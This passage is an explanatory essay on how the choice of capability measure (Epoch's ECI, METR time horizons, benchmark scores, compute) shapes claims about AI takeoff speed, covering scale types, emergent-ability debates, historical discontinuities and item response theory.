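# Choosing the capability measure for AI takeoff speed

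## What a takeoff claim measures

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. People planning for takeoff care about its speed because a change over months may not leave the time to adapt that a change over decades would. Most arguments about takeoff speed are about the shape of a graph of capability over time. Drawing that graph requires a capability measure, a quantity that represents how able AI systems are, and the graph's shape can depend on which measure is chosen.

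Two well-known charts show how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that it fits statistically to a model's results on many tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The table below gives both measures for four frontier models, meaning models that were among the most capable when they came out. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

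| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

The ECI score rose by an average of about 0.8 points a month from GPT-4 to o1, just under 1 point a month from o1 to GPT-5, and about 0.8 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which is close to a straight line. Over the same three periods, the time horizon grew by an average of under 2 minutes a month, then 18, then 90.

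Both charts are somewhat less clear than that. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. Post-training is everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful outputs). The first "reasoning" models, which post-training taught to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's line has one bend, with a slope of 6 ECI points a year for the best models without such reasoning and 14 for the best models with it. The time horizons have wide error bars. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, as Timothy Lee reports, and at 5 hours the last stretch would be hardly steeper than the one before it.

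People usually see METR's chart with a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same amount, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. Epoch AI took logarithms of the time horizons for this reason when it compared them with its own index in April 2026. The two charts therefore show nearly the same thing about the models. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls them essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. The remaining dispute is about spacing, such as whether going from 3 hours to 12 is a bigger or smaller advance than going from 4 minutes to 40.

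### Order, distance and zero

An ordinal scale gives only order. Places in a race are ordinal, because second is ahead of third by an unspecified amount. An interval scale also has steps of equal size. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 1° to 2° is the same increase in temperature as going from 2° to 3°. But 2° is not twice as hot as 1°, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero.

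Exam marks are easy to misread because the same number can be on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers but only on an ordinal scale as a measure of ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first has 50% more correct answers, but all we can conclude about their ability is little more than that the first is probably better at maths. A pupil who gets 0 may still know some maths, and going from 4 to 6 may be far easier than going from 8 to 10.

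Different claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. "This model is better than that one" requires only a ranking. Even the ranking can depend on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. "Progress is accelerating", "AI is hitting a wall" and "this was a bigger leap than the last one" compare differences, so they require an interval scale.

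Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says these numbers are arbitrary. An earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Dividing 150 by 130 to conclude that GPT-5 is 15% more capable would therefore be meaningless. Claims of exponential growth in capability have the same problem, because whether the percentage increase is constant depends on where zero lies.

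A claim that progress is "twice as fast" needs only an interval scale, without a true zero, because it compares two rates. Moving the scale's zero doesn't change any difference, and changing the size of the unit multiplies both rates equally. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind in the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI automating that research.

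If the capability scale is spaced wrongly, a threshold like this would be crossed without any real acceleration, or never crossed. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time of time horizons at 196 days (about seven months). If that pace held exactly, each seven-month stretch would add twice as many minutes as the one before, so speed measured in minutes would double every seven months while speed measured in doublings stayed constant.

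### Lewis's argument

Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability now in use tracks something related to capability, but that none has steps that always represent the same amount of improvement.

The argument depends on two inferences that anyone interpreting a test score has to make. The first is from the score to what the test measures, such as from marks on a maths test to skill at answering maths questions. The second is from that skill to what the reader cares about, which might be mathematical ability or the power to make discoveries. Claims about order only require that higher scores tend to go with more of what matters, since the higher scorer is then probably the better one. Claims about distance require both relationships to be close to laws of nature, because stretching or compressing the scale at either step changes which differences look large.

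Sometimes the links are that tight. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, ignoring acceleration. The links are usually looser, as in football. A stopwatch measures a player's running speed well, and faster players are better, other things equal, but running 10% faster doesn't make someone 10% better at football. Ball control is harder to measure, because each extra point on a skills test may not reflect the same amount of skill.

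Lewis finds AI measures breaking at one link or the other. His most telling case is the time horizon, which looks like the best candidate for a ratio scale because minutes have a real zero and real multiples. METR's estimate is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single version change would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes this. (The estimate for Opus 4.6 is noisy, as Lewis admits, but any steadily doubling quantity yields similar comparisons.)

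Taking logarithms of task length doesn't fully correct the uneven spacing either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly each time the human working time doubles. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

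A capability measure can be accurate and still not show what people care about. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index, the ECI. A high ECI score shows that a model does well across many tests, but the score alone doesn't show how much of an employee's job the model can do.

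Epoch AI partly agrees with Lewis. It warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, but it calls the ECI itself linear, in the sense that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis rejects even the claim about impressiveness. He argues that the spacing of ECI scores comes from an assumption in the statistical model, much as the spacing of IQ scores comes from a decision to fit them to a bell curve. The difference in intelligence between IQ 130 and 145 may equal the difference between 85 and 100 only by convention.

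He still thinks people can roughly order some distances without a scale. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. He also allows that AI may one day get a common scale, as temperature did. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, and physicists settled on a common scale only after a long back-and-forth between theory and instruments. But those thermometers differed by small distortions and could be checked against fixed points such as freezing and boiling, whereas AI measures differ in the whole shape of their curves and have few fixed points.

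### Measures for a purpose

A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested doing roughly what engineers do. They list the outcomes they need to know about and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from those quantities, and keep testing whether it still works. This process doesn't require measuring "capability". The commenter added that even the Kelvin scale has equal steps only for some purposes. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so someone budgeting for a refrigerator can't treat all degrees alike.

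This seems right, and Lewis reaches a similar view. He advises replacing the general question with specific ones and arguing about those in their own units. To judge whether AI is a major risk to cybersecurity, he suggests looking at recorded incidents and insurance premiums, among other things. "The 50% time horizon on METR's tasks doubled in seven months" is likewise true or false whatever one thinks about capability in general. But someone who relies on that narrower statement can't move straight from it to a conclusion about takeoff. They also need to explain what a longer time horizon leads to, and that explanation has to fit evidence such as Hong's.

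It helps to sort the candidate measures by where they sit between the making of an AI system and its effects on the world.

| Family | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), spending | How much ability the inputs buy |
| Prediction error | Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text | What better prediction lets a model do |
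| Test performance | Benchmark scores, the ECI, time horizons | Whether success on tests carries over to real work |
| Outputs | Revenue, productivity, research results | How much of the change comes from AI, and how much from prices, habits or other inputs |
| Power | An actor's ability to get its way against the resistance of others | How to measure it at all |

The measures near the top have the cleanest units. Compute is a count of operations, with a true zero, and a developer can know it before training starts. But it is far removed from the effects a government or a worker would notice. Lewis points out that a model with ten times the effective compute of another (its training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needn't be ten times as capable. Measures near the bottom have less clean units but are closer to those effects. Most people would readily agree that a doubling of unemployment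 matters, but economic figures arrive late, which makes them poor at early warning. Lewis still considers them the least bad summary for a general audience. The delay may make them unacceptable to someone who has to act before the effects show up.

### Stating the claim

Choosing a measure therefore starts with the decision it has to inform. A legislator may want to know how many years a new law has to take effect, while an AI company may be deciding whether to add safeguards before its next model. These are different questions, so one chart need not serve both. The claim then needs a named quantity, a population of systems (one company's models or everyone's, public models only or unreleased ones too), and a start and end point.

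In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as capabilities now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used the ECI as one of its measures. Cotra reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

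They can, however, do the calculation with public scores from Epoch AI. Anthropic's models gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, the ratio drops to 1.4. These rates are crude because each is based on only two models, and most of the scores have a margin of error of a few points.

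Changing which models are counted makes a bigger difference. For the best model from any company, Epoch AI fits a single straight line of 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, so the rate does not double in that period. If the comparison starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, the rate more than doubles, from 6 to 14 points a year, but that increase dates from the arrival of reasoning models, a year before the speed-up that METR describes.

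Although all of these figures use the same index, "AI progress has doubled in speed" could refer to any of them or to none. Someone could check a more specific claim, such as that the ECI score of Anthropic's best public model rose about 1.7 times as fast from September 2025 to June 2026 as it had from February 2024 to September 2025.

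## Checking whether a jump comes from the scale

Even a claim that specific leaves open whether the models sped up or the scale only made it look that way. Calculus helps separate the two. Let x be whatever is really changing, such as the share of words a model gets right, and let y be the number on the chart. Then y = f(x(t)), where t is time and f is the function that turns x into y. Assume that f always rises, so a better model gets a higher number. Such a function is a monotone transformation, which keeps the order of values but can change the distances between them.

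By the chain rule, the speed of y is

y′ = f′(x) · x′

and differentiating again gives its acceleration:

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

Here x′ and x″ are the speed and acceleration of x, and f′ and f″ are the slope and bend of the scale. The term f′(x) · x″ comes from real acceleration in x, while f″(x) · (x′)² comes from the bend in the scale and remains even if x never accelerates.

Suppose x rises by exactly one unit a year, so that x″ is zero and only the bend matters. If the chart shows 2 to the power x, the readings go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and progress looks explosive. If it shows the logarithm of x, the same progress seems to be petering out. The logistic curve, an S-shaped function that statisticians use to turn ability into a chance of success, does both. Its readings can go 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, which looks like a takeoff followed by a wall, though x kept the same pace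 throughout. (Any test with a maximum score produces a wall like this as models approach the maximum.)

A scale can also hide a real acceleration. A logarithmic axis, for example, shows steady doubling as a straight line. You can straighten any unbroken curve that keeps rising by relabelling each height with the date the curve reached it. So finding a scale on which a speed-up disappears proves very little unless there is a separate reason to use that scale.

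Some claims don't depend on the choice at all:

| Claim | Does it survive a monotone transformation? |
|---|---|
| Model B is ahead of model A | Yes |
| The best model passed a fixed level in March | Yes |
| Going from one fixed level to another took 14 months | Yes |
| The score fell and then recovered | Yes |
| Progress was faster this year than last year | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
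| This release was a bigger step than the last one | No |

A statement like "It took 14 months to get from this level to that one" holds on every scale, as long as both levels stay fixed, though it is hard to choose two levels that matter. Comparing the speeds of two companies as they pass the same level also gives the same result on every scale, because f′(x) is the same for both and cancels out. But most claims of acceleration compare one company's speed at a low level with its speed at a high level, and that result depends on the scale.

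### All-or-nothing scoring

Test scoring is a common source of bends. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per 1,000 | Whole 20-token answer right | Answer length with a 50% chance of being all right |
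|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 12% | 7 tokens |
| 0.95 | 50 | 36% | 14 tokens |
| 0.99 | 10 | 82% | 69 tokens |

Every column describes the same three models, but which step looks bigger depends on the column. Per-token accuracy rose by 5 points and then by 4, so the first step looks slightly larger. The share of fully right answers rose by 24 points and then by 46, so the second step looks nearly twice as large.

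The distortion is worse at lower accuracies. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the share of fully correct answers rises from about one in a million to about 1%. On a test with 100 questions, this large improvement would hardly show. The score rises faster at higher accuracies. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 3 points, and going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15. Someone who saw only the test score would think that the model had made no progress and then suddenly learned the task.

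### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued at length about whether this explains some of the most striking charts in AI. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its charts plotted performance against model scale, mostly the computation used in training, but the same mathematics applies when the horizontal axis is time.

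One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training computation grew by several factors of ten, and then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but Google's much larger PaLM scored above chance. If abilities really appear this suddenly, small models give little warning of what larger ones will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

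Wei and colleagues themselves noted that giving credit only for exact matches could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six of the tasks, they also measured the models' prediction error on the right answer and found that it fell even among small models whose scores hadn't changed. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

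A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the scoring could also explain jumps on multiple-choice questions. The usual rule gives the model a mark if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. If the strongest wrong option stays at 28% while the right option rises from 27% to 29%, the mark goes from 0 to 1.

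"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested whether jumps come from the scale by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict rule. A short test can easily miss such low success rates, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

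Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that many researchers had contributed to. More than 92% of the jumps that others had reported there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. That figure depends partly on how often people used those rules, so the rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

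Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes jumps made on purpose. Small networks were trained to compress and rebuild images, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. Counting the images whose error fell below a cutoff instead made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear suddenly.

Some transformation will smooth out almost any curve, so I think how persuasive the smooth version is depends on where the transformation came from.

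Schaeffer and colleagues derived the bend from the marking rule, rather than searching for a scale that happened to straighten the line. The rule also implied that accuracy should fall roughly geometrically as answers get longer, and it did, even though errors on different tokens aren't really independent. But they tested only four models, and outsiders couldn't test PaLM and some of the other models with reported jumps. The paper claims only that some reported jumps are mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

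### Jumps that remain

Later experiments found jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned a general method and one for models that hadn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous error score.

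As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A chart with one model at each size can therefore show a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. Companies rarely train a frontier model many times, so a surprising result from a single release may be partly due to luck. It is hard to say how much, because Zhao and colleagues studied small models and partly retrained ones.

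*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of the model OLMo3-32B from different points in its training. In one test, the prompt held a series of easy sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model could either do the last sum or continue the sequence. It answered the last sum correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

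A monotone transformation can't turn a steady rise into a fall and a recovery, so something in the model must have gotten worse. Strict scoring could still have made a small dip look like a collapse. Wen and colleagues checked this by plotting the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one, and the swings remained. Meanwhile, the model's scores on ten common datasets stayed stable.

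A smooth overall trend can hide sudden changes in individual skills in other ways too. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also from 2026, compares the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

 For most of the grammatical rules in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, the gap between the two log-probabilities widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. Different rules arrived at different times, while the model's general prediction error fell smoothly. (Whether particular abilities appear at particular levels of prediction error is a separate question.)

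*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems fair. But it doesn't show that AI as a whole advances in jumps, because most of the evidence concerns narrow skills within one training run or one family of small models, and an average over many skills can rise steadily even if each skill improves in jumps.

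### When a jump in the score matters anyway

Even a jump that comes entirely from all-or-nothing marking can matter, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, one wrong digit in the account number is enough to make a payment fail. If a model is used only to fill in such numbers, the all-or-nothing score measures its usefulness better than per-token accuracy does.

The effect is larger for long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how the length of task a model can finish depends on its accuracy at each step. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. For that length to increase from 2 steps to 4, 8, 16 and 32, per-step accuracy has to rise from 71% to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Real models don't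 fit this formula exactly, since their accuracy can change during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Which scale is better depends on the consequences of failure. Lewis gives two opposite cases in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. A system that attempts scientific breakthroughs might be transformative at any success rate above zero, and raising that rate further would matter less.

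So calling a jump an artefact of the metric can mislead as much as taking it at face value. The share of payments a model gets entirely right is the better measure of when it becomes useful for payments, but per-token accuracy is better for anticipating that point because it moves long before the strict score does. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise think smoother metrics are probably better for forecasting.

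### Measuring historical jumps in years

Another way to judge a jump is to ask how long the same progress would have taken at the old pace. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for past technologies to get a sense of how likely AI is to leap suddenly on the way to human level. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took 5, so the invention counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

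AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century ahead of the earlier trend that the researchers also judged to be a clear break from it. Because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, they treat the rate of jumps they found as a rough upper bound for similar trends.

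Even when a discontinuity is measured in years, its size depends on how one continues the old trend. In the example above, 2 units a year at 600 is also growth of a third of a percent a year. If the trend was exponential, going from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years instead of 100, and the discontinuity shrinks from 95 years to 81. The choice of trend can matter much more for bigger jumps.

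The SS *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, is the clearest case. It measured 22,990 tons by an old British measure of cargo capacity, compared with 3,759 for the Royal Navy's largest warship of 1852. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses the navy's record-breaking ships as a stand-in for ships in general. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, also fits the earlier ships well, and it makes the *Great Eastern* only 11 years early.

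This is the problem of the bent scale again. Extending an exponential trend assumes that the logarithm of tonnage changes at a constant rate, and extending the hyperbola assumes the same of 1 divided by tonnage cubed. So whoever picks the trend also picks the scale on which normal progress is steady. We also learn little about the ship from the 11 years, because the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, however large. Ships didn't become infinitely large in 1869, which is a good reason to distrust the hyperbola, but someone extrapolating in 1858 wouldn't have had that evidence.

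We can measure this jump without choosing a trend by counting the years until another ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length. That happened in 1899, 41 years after the *Great Eastern*'s launch. The count depends only on dates and a fixed length, so it is the same on any scale, but we can make it only in hindsight.

A jump can also hold up under every reasonable trend for one quantity and be missing from another that matters just as much. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and by over 3,000 years on the other trends it tried. But it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the cost data are thin. It estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, compared with roughly $10,500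 for a ton of TNT in 1920, both in 2014 dollars.

### A short test for a claimed jump

For a chart that seems to show a jump or a speed-up in AI, a few checks catch most of these problems.

1. Replot it. For quantities without an upper limit, such as minutes or dollars, use a logarithmic axis. For percentages, use the logit, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. It stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 98% to 99%. If the bend disappears, the claim needs an argument for preferring the original axis. If it remains, that is some evidence of a real change, but not proof.

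2. Give partial credit. Rescore the same outputs by the share of steps or tokens that are right, or by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and add questions if the weaker models scored zero. Take the three models with 12%, 36% and 82% of their answers fully right, and suppose they came out a year apart. Their scores rose faster in the second year, and still do on a logit axis, with gains of 1.4 and then 2.1. Per-token accuracy rose slightly more slowly. "The share of fully right answers is rising faster" is then true, while "the model is improving faster" depends on the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

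3. Check the spacing of releases. Plot every model by date, not by version number, and look for gaps. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested included one with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 175 billion, with nothing in between, so even a gradual rise across that gap would look like a step. Gaps in time affect impressions as well. Lewis recounts that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although an early version of Epoch AI's index put it at about twice the size. One explanation that the index's creators offered is that more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already seen much of the improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived.

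## Measuring progress with test scores and combined indices

Most claims about AI progress are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. Benchmark scores are easy to produce and check. But a score can't go above 100%, and AI can keep improving after reaching it, so any one benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. A chart spanning several years has to combine many benchmarks.

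### How a benchmark wears out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from genetics to international law. Random guessing would score about 25%. According to Timothy Lee, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. The test is saturated, which means it can no longer separate the best systems because they score near its maximum.

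On a logistic curve, steady gains in ability produce scores that accelerate and then level off. In the table below, ability rises by the same amount at each step. The last row rescales the same curve to run between MMLU's guessing floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%.

| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test from 0 to 100% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
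| Gain over the previous step, in points | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |
| Score on a test from 25% to 93.5% | 28% | 33% | 43% | 59% | 75% | 85% | 90% |

If MMLU followed this curve, GPT-2 would be at about −2, GPT-3 at −1 and GPT-4.1 at 3. The 3.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 would amount to 0.8 of a step, compared with 1.15 steps for the 11.5 points between GPT-2 and GPT-3. So a small gain at high scores can reflect a good deal of progress. But near the ceiling, correcting for the curve is sensitive to small errors in the estimate of the ceiling itself. If faulty questions put the ceiling at 92% instead of 93.5%, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 grows to 1.2 steps and overtakes the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which hardly changes.

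In the steep middle of the logistic curve, a given error in forecasting ability produces a larger error in the predicted score. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, range from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge even Fields Medalists. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He underestimated ability by 3.5 steps on the logistic curve, which is a large error, but even a much smaller one would have looked bad. If ability is two steps higher than expected, a forecast of 32% is followed by a score of 78%, while a forecast of 2% is followed by a score of only 13%.

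FrontierMath is also nearing saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the same problem in many tests of reasoning in science, maths and coding. It attributes this to their use of text-only questions that are quick to do, easy to grade and better suited to human experts than to AI, a combination that no longer makes a test hard. A test that drops any one of these features is still hard, but it takes longer and costs more to build.

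### Joining tests together

When one test saturates, a harder one can measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* compares models' scores on three mathematics tests with their scores on an early version of the ECI. Two of the tests are GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American high-school competition.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
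|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95 | 7% | – | – |
| LLaMA-33B | 109 | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o3-mini | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

Each test is informative for a while before a more difficult one replaces it, but the difference in difficulty is hard to measure. GPT-4 scored near the top of the range on GSM8K and near the bottom on the mock AIME, so its scores are little help in estimating that difference for these two tests.

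Schools faced this problem long before AI companies did. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat exams of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI, and Epoch AI built the ECI on their work. The central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C and D are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

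A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one can soon do nearly all of them. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, the slope is shallow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same overall difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. Neither design is better in general. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive over only a narrow range of ability, while spreading the same number of questions over a wide range leaves few at each level and makes the results noisier.

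### A worked example

Suppose that three models take two tests, with these results:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability if the hard test has slope 1 | Capability if the hard test has slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 | 3 |

1. Give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A's 50% then puts its capability at 0, and B's 88% puts it at 2, because σ(2) = 0.88.

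2. Use B, which took both tests, to place the hard test. B got 27%, and σ(−1) = 0.27. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be one unit above B, at 3.

3. Place C. Its 73% puts it one unit above the hard test, at 4. We now have a distance between A and C, although they never took the same test.

The weak point is the slope in step 2. We had four scores but five unknowns: the three capabilities and the hard test's difficulty and slope. With a slope of 2, B would be only half a unit below the hard test and C half a unit above it, which puts C at 3. This solution fits every score perfectly, as the original one does, but it makes the gain from B to C half as large as the gain from A to B, instead of equal to it. Whether we conclude that progress held steady or slowed down therefore depends on the slope we choose for the hard test.

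Having more models take both tests can show which solution is right. A fourth model with a capability of 1 would get 73% on the easy test. On the hard test, it would get 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if the slope is 2. Having C take the easy test would help less, because the two solutions predict scores of 98% and 95%, and a few faulty questions could hide that gap.

The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting two scores. If we put A at 130 and C at 150 in our example, B gets 140 with one slope and 143 with the other.

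With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. For the current ECI, Epoch AI estimates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. Neither of GPT-4's scores in the table of mathematics tests would count towards the four.

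The method uses no release dates or training compute, so when the ECI rises in a straight line over time, that trend isn't built into the method.

### The assumed curve

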